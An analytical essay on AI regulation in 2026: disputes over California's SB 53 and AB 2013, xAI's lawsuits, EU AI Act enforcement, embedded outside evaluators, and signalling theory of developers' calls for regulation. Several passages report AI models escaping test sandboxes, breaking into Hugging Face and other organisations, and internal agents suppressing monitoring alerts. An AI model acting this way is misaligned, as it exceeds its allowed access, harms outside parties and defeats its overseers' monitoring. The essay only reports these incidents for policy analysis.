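OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

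This answer is reasonable on cybersecurity, since the public could already see that OpenAI considered Astra dangerous, but poor on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. It also treats the newer framework as a description of OpenAI's practices, although SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks.

OpenAI's position was stronger in February, when the two sides disagreed about a condition in the text. The promise to assign tiers was plain, and OpenAI did not explain why it had published none. It may have overlooked them or not wanted to publish the ratings.

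### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

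Hugging Face found that the intrusion had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The breach is serious but falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A plausible reason to exclude evaluations is that developers look for dangerous abilities by asking models to do dangerous things, and they might test less if they had to report every alarming result. That reason does not apply once a test harms another company.

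Because of the exclusion, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose hacking by its models, although California requires companies to disclose data breaches when they are hacked. Even when SB 53 does require a report, the developer sends it to a state office and need not tell the public.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that his work is not finished. Legislators had softened the bill to overcome industry resistance, but this does not show that any company asked them to exclude models still in testing. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to those models, so it wanted a stricter law on this point.

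### California's suit against OpenAI

After the break-in, state officials turned to older, more general laws. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could run those tests safely. A pause would reduce the danger of another escape, but OpenAI would know less about what its models can do.

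California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites these two laws and not SB 53, but breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

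Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, despite assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, an allegation similar to the Midas Project's complaints under SB 53.

OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to disclose most of the incidents, so the gap alone does not prove deception. Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

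The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once for each entity, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models. A court order on testing could affect the company more than a modest fine would.

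OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes, which supports his point but doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. As of early December, no court filing by OpenAI answering the allegations had been reported.

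The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office. Withholding information can be an effective way to resist a law. But companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers, and Bonta's office served one of its subpoenas on September 30, less than seven weeks before it sued.

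OpenAI's disclosures have become evidence against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that voluntarily publishes its failures therefore takes a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. A reporting duty that covered every large developer would reduce this disadvantage.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

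Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has challenged AI laws more directly. On December 29, 2025, it sued to block AB 2013, a California law due to take effect three days later. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data, how much there is and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since 2022, whatever the size of the developer.

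Although AB 2013 is not primarily a safety law, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, defends it on safety grounds. The page argues that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI to make biological and other weapons, and that outsiders cannot check whether that data was removed unless developers disclose what they trained on. But a high-level summary might be too general to help outsiders check.

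**Trade secrets.** The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's complaint called AB 2013, California's training data law, a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company later argued that even a partial list of its data sources could show rivals what data to collect.

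The strength of xAI's claim that the law destroys its secrets depends on how much detail the law requires. A developer that disclosed only that it used "public web pages, licensed books and user conversations" would tell rivals almost nothing, but naming every publisher and the number of articles from each might give them something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that if California accepts those summaries, xAI will find it hard to show that the law destroys its secrets. The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because a company that built a dataset then could not have known that California would later make it describe the contents.

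xAI also argues that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. The law does not define "high-level", so a developer cannot be sure how much to publish. But this argument is in tension with xAI's trade-secrets argument, because if nobody can tell whether the law requires details, it is hard to prove that it takes valuable ones. xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of sources.

xAI's third argument is that California is violating its right to free speech by forcing it to speak. The outcome may depend on which of three tests the court applies.

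| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A valid interest in having the information disclosed | The trial judge, on the early evidence |
| Rational basis | A reasonable purpose for requiring factual, uncontroversial information | California |

California says the summaries help people choose between AI products, which it calls "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI replies that the law partly reflects concern about bias in AI systems, a controversial subject. Sokhansanj points out that AB 2013 does not ask developers to report on bias.

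In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law while the case continued. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. Bernal could still decide differently after a full hearing.

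xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case during the appeal, and the disclosure duty remains in force. Unlike the tobacco companies that challenged graphic warnings, xAI has not gained any delay.

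### What a win for xAI would do to other laws

The consequences of a win would depend on which argument succeeded. A ruling on vagueness would mainly affect AB 2013's wording. A ruling on trade secrets would probably do limited damage to SB 53, because that law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

A broad ruling on free speech could do much more harm, because SB 53 also requires companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts see a threat to the New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI as well. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in the western states, but courts elsewhere could adopt its reasoning. Sokhansanj adds that xAI's arguments would call financial, environmental and health disclosures into question. Those arguments resemble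 the free-speech claims that tobacco companies lost in the Fifth Circuit in 2024.

California could also win the appeal but leave its other laws easier to challenge. If the Ninth Circuit upheld AB 2013 but agreed with Bernal that intermediate scrutiny applies, developers would have better grounds to challenge later disclosure rules than they would under the test California prefers.

Opponents of the suit expect xAI to lose. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting California, thinks the courts will probably side with the state. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, calls xAI's chances "probably pretty low" but thinks the possible consequences are serious enough to justify the effort.

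### Colorado and Minnesota

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as an employer's software unfairly rejecting applicants of one race. In its complaint, xAI (2026) accused Colorado of trying to build "the State's preferred views" into AI models. It also argued that Colorado was interfering with commerce between states and violating the rights to due process and equal protection, as PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports.

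The free-speech argument against the Colorado law is different from the one in California. AB 2013 makes a developer describe its product, while xAI said the Colorado law would make it change what its product tells people. Colorado could answer that a duty to avoid discrimination regulates conduct, such as hiring decisions, even if the software produces words.

No court had to choose between these views. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first lawsuit to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department, xAI and Colorado's attorney general then jointly asked for a pause because legislators might soon replace or amend the law. In late April, a magistrate judge granted the pause and protected companies from penalties while it lasted.

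Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The repeal gave xAI much of what it wanted without a ruling, though the company's lawsuit may not have caused it.

xAI's third suit challenges a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued on July 27, less than a week before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in early October, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

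### Does the EU's AI Act cover models that escape testing?

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 3% would be $15 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

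The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the office very cooperative before August, but says it now expects developers to have prepared their documents and either signed its code of practice or complied in another way. The office also asked developers of the most powerful models about their duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

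On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's questions for developers cover security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question is whether developers run their models in environments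 the models cannot escape.

Some lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Others disagree. The models in the July break-in included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. If the exemption protects only unreleased models, the Act might cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not the more capable model. This could also depend on where OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol available, and the Commission has declined to say which versions people can use in the EU.

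The Commission could also argue that the duty to reduce a released model's risks includes testing it securely. A developer could reply that the exemption would then protect very little. Both arguments seem reasonable. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by stating what happens when a test affects outsiders. SB 53 has a similar gap.

It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic will rely on the exemption. Doing so would be weak evidence of bad faith, because the exemption is part of the Act. Refusing to provide information that would show whether the exemption applies would be stronger evidence.

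### Which disputes meet the strict definition?

The strict definition requires the same firm to have publicly supported the law that it contests.

| Developer and law | Developer's position on that law | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 53 | Resisted it, then supported it after it was signed | Not clearly |
| OpenAI, California's general laws | No known endorsement | No |
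| xAI, laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota | No known endorsement | No |
| OpenAI, EU AI Act | Lobbied to soften the draft | No |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Endorsed it before it was signed | Partly |

OpenAI praised SB 53 two months before the dispute over the missing tiers, so this case comes fairly close to a firm fighting the application of a law it supported. But OpenAI says it already complies, and it has not asked a court or the legislature to weaken the duty. Its answer would count as fighting the law's application only if it meant that developers could ignore promises in their own frameworks.

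Musk supported SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. The laws that xAI is fighting concern training data, discrimination and fake nude images, so he can oppose them without contradicting himself. The free-speech argument against AB 2013 is harder to reconcile with that support, since a broad win could weaken SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. xAI could have limited its case to trade secrets and vagueness, which would have put other safety laws at less risk.

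The table includes Anthropic because of its leaked federal bill, which would have overridden SB 53, not because of a lawsuit. Asking Congress to override a law is one way to fight its application, but the draft would have replaced California's duties with federal ones. Whether Anthropic was trying to weaken SB 53 or replace it with a national equivalent depends largely on what its promised revision requires.

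## What would make an AI developer's call for regulation credible?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation and later sought weaker terms, so legislators have reason to doubt the next call. A developer is sincere, in the sense used here, if it wants the law to constrain it even when that costs it money. Economists would describe a general call for regulation as cheap talk, because it costs nothing to make and an insincere developer can make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an act that is much more expensive for an insincere actor than for a sincere one.

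### Why talk alone conveys so little

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener and may want a different decision. The speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its models are on a scale from 0 to 100, and legislators consider every level equally likely. Legislators want a law exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the developer wants one 10 points milder. If legislators believed the exact figure the developer reported, it would report 50 when the true danger was 60. Legislators would learn to add 10, the developer would understate the danger further, and its figures would become useless.

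A vaguer statement can still be credible. If the developer says only that the danger is "low" (below 70) or "high" (above 70), legislators choose the middle of that range, a strictness of 35 or 85. When the danger is exactly 70, the developer wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. It does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. But if the developer wants a law at least 25 points milder than legislators do, they learn nothing even from its vague statements. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when people want the same thing, but nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed.

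Calling for regulation can draw criticism. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats costless lying and verifiable information as two ends of a range, and a call for regulation probably belongs near the costless end. An insincere company would have attracted the same accusations, so facing them is weak evidence of sincerity.

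The theory of costly signals goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the standard example, capable workers can earn a degree more easily, so employers can infer something about ability from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* gives the general condition that a signal must cost some senders less than others. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts such signals with "burning money", which costs every sender the same.

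Accepting outside inspections can make a developer's call for regulation credible if inspections would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose being believed is worth $30 million to either developer. Inspections would cost the careful developer $10 million in staff time, but they would cost the careless one $100 million because inspectors would find problems it had to fix. Only the careful developer would accept them. A donation to a safety charity would not distinguish the two, because it would cost both the same amount. Both would gain from donating $20 million to be believed, and neither would gain from donating $40 million.

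### How much should a call for regulation change anyone's mind?

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, half are sincere about wanting regulation. If 90% of the sincere developers and 80% of the insincere ones call for regulation, legislators hear 170 calls, 90 of them sincere. A call therefore raises the probability that a developer is sincere from 50% to only about 53%. If 60% of the sincere developers and 10% of the insincere ones endorse a named bill with penalties, 60 of the 70 endorsements are sincere, so an endorsement raises the probability to about 86%.

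| What the developer does | Sincere developers that do it | Insincere developers that do it | Probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for regulation | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Endorses a named bill with penalties | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Does not endorse that bill | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Endorses a similar bill that cannot pass | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The last row is based on the assumption that far more insincere developers endorse a bill when they expect it to fail. An endorsement is then only slightly stronger evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation.

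A developer's credibility also depends on how sincere people thought developers were to begin with. Someone who thinks 20% of developers are sincere would put the chance that a particular developer is sincere at 22% after its call for regulation and 60% after the endorsement. Legislators who start with different estimates can therefore disagree about whether to trust a developer even when they agree about what it did.

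### Taking a position before the vote

When a developer endorses the exact text of a bill, others can hold it to that text. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI supported the Illinois law that requires audits. But Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it already did, so an insincere developer in its position could have endorsed the bill almost as easily. Endorsing a bill that forbade one of the developer's current practices would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

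In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered five principles for a federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). These five principles are more specific than a call for regulation, but the "speed limits" could be too loose to slow anyone down. Amodei called the principles an early outline, and two of the three main federal bills came out only that week. Anthropic's position on those bills will be better evidence of whether its call for regulation is credible.

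A developer can also endorse one proposal in public and promote another in private. In Hashim's view, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would arguably have made it even harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Developers can state their objections before a bill passes, as Anthropic did when it asked for changes to SB 1047. A useful objection identifies a clause and proposes other wording. Legislators can then change the clause or keep it, and the developer has to decide whether to support the result. The easiest way to fake this is to object so broadly that the objection covers any later lawsuit, which Altria's free-speech reservations in 2009 came close to doing.

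### Lobbying records, trade associations and fees

**Publishing all lobbying** would be a good signal because it would do more harm to a developer whose private requests contradict its public ones. A developer could post every proposed amendment and every letter to officials. The big developers publish only some of their proposals, as Anthropic's leaked bill showed, and federal lobbying reports are a poor substitute. A developer could still fake full disclosure by making requests by telephone or through an association.

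An association can also oppose a law that one of its members supports. The member can publicly correct the association or leave it, as Apple left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over climate policy. A correction requires little sacrifice, but it stops the association from claiming to speak for that member. Leaving requires more, because the company loses the association's help on other issues, such as tax. Leaving is weaker evidence that the company supports the law if it then pays another group to make the same arguments.

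Developers could also offer to **fund the regulator**. Google has proposed an industry-funded body, and chemical companies already pay fees to the EPA. Offering to pay a fixed fee is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless one would pay the same amount. Support for a larger inspection budget is stronger evidence, since inspections cost developers more if they break the rules. But an agency that depends on voluntary payments may be reluctant to offend the companies that make them, and a flat fee could burden smaller rivals. Congress could avoid the first problem by setting the fee in the statute.

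### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Accepting outside inspectors is the signal leading developers have recently used most. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on September 12.

In October, Anthropic began giving independent researchers employee-level access, starting with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's *Our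 first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | A few models and selected evaluations |
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
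| What the company may redact | Information in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Evaluator may comment on redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The OpenAI terms are clearly weaker. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so this restriction could hide important findings from the public. However, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused.

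Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to make them. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the pledge.

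At Anthropic, outside access has already led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. An arrangement designed only for publicity would probably not have produced that finding.

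The public could not check much of METR's evidence, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

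Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the redacted information could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason is plausible, since METR was studying how fast Anthropic's own research was accelerating. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

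In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still needs companies to grant it access.

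Developers also choose when to accept scrutiny. Days before Altman's pledge, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. By December, White was calling the company's work with the UK's AI Security Institute an important collaboration. A developer could fake openness by letting evaluators examine only its safest projects.

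Outside evaluation also does less to distinguish any one developer as it becomes common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. After that date, the terms a developer accepts will be more informative than whether it has an auditor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that without enough access, resources and influence on decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

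### The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause is a useful test of voluntary commitments because the company made it years before it expected to face the hardest requirements. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

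On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its safety plans became "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. For example, a RAND report had described the highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

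The original promise affected the company's behaviour. Anthropic says it developed better filters against biological and chemical weapons to comply, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It also says it could implement them "at reasonable costs", but might not be able to at higher levels. Anthropic therefore kept the promise while it was affordable and withdrew it before the most expensive part applied, much as a firm might endorse a statute and later fight its costly clauses.

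But Anthropic announced the change openly. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this showed more integrity than silently breaking the commitment later would have. Anthropic had also considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. A sincere developer might well conclude that pausing achieves little if its competitors continue. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was insincere in 2023, but good evidence that a sincere promise may not last if only the company can enforce it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

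In November, Amodei announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this and other voluntary steps a "demonstration of our belief" in his principles. A delay that has begun is more convincing than a promise to pause someday, because the company is already giving something up. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready.

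Developers could also promise to bring later legal challenges only on grounds they name in advance. No leading developer appears to have done so. A developer might promise, for example, never to contest the duty to have outside audits, but reserve the right to sue if the regulator skips the comment period or publishes the developer's security secrets. The developer could withdraw this promise too, or let an association sue in its place, but the promise would make a reversal easy to recognise. If Altria had promised in 2009 to accept pictures on cigarette packs, its subsidiary could not have brought its free-speech claim without plainly breaking that promise.

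### Do these tests ask too much of companies?

Companies have a right to judicial review, and courts do correct agencies' mistakes, as one did with the FDA's guidance on cigarette labels. An AI developer would therefore be unwise to promise to accept every rule an agency writes, and legislators should not ask it to. They can reasonably ask it not to contest the central duties of a law it endorsed.

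Directors who say they owe it to shareholders to fight an expensive rule usually have a choice, because American courts generally defer to directors' business judgement. A board can decide that the company's reputation or the law's purpose matters more than a lawsuit. Anthropic's directors also have to balance profit against a public purpose, because the company is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders' interests give a board a better reason to examine a bill carefully before endorsing it than to change sides afterward.

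The most practical objection to harshly criticizing every later complaint is that it would discourage companies from supporting any law. Suppose there are equal numbers of sincere and insincere developers, and the criticism cuts the share of sincere ones who endorse a bill from 60% to 20%. Suppose also that 10% of insincere developers endorse it either way, because they care less about the criticism. The probability that an endorser is sincere would then fall from 86% to 67%. Critics would have fewer allies and learn less from each endorsement. They should save their strongest criticism for developers that attack a duty they had clearly accepted.

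Some sincere developers will fail these tests. A small company may not be able to afford inspectors, and a large one may refuse to endorse a bill it thinks would not work. In the table, a developer that declines to endorse the bill still has a 31% chance of being sincere.

### What can lawmakers do whatever the motive?

A well-written law should work even if legislators have misjudged the companies that support it. Legislators can start by settling disputed terms in the text, which Congress failed to do for generic drug names in 1962 and for chemicals with several uses in 2016. An AI law should specify whether it covers a model that harms outsiders during testing.

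A bill may lose the votes it needs if it defines a term. In that case, Congress can at least state expressly in the statute that the agency decides what the term means. Goodwin and Holm found that agencies usually win in court when Congress has given them that discretion.

Legislators should also avoid letting each company define its own duties, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. A law could set a minimum, such as testing by two outside teams before release, and require a developer to follow the safety framework it had in force when training began. There is a good argument for flexibility, since Anthropic struggled to apply even its own thresholds. Congress could let an agency set and update such thresholds, as long as the company does not have the final say.

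A law could let the regulator choose the evaluators and read their full reports. This would keep commercial secrets from competitors without letting a company decide how much of the evidence the government sees.

Finally, the law needs money for **enforcement**. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $5 million. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, as it is for one violation of SB 53, skipping the test pays even if the developer is certain to be fined. If the penalty is $50 million, skipping pays only when the chance of a fine is below 10%. An agency with too few inspectors may not achieve even a 10% chance, so a bill with large penalties and a small enforcement budget could constrain developers very little. A developer that endorses such a bill accepts little unless it also supports adequate funding for enforcement.
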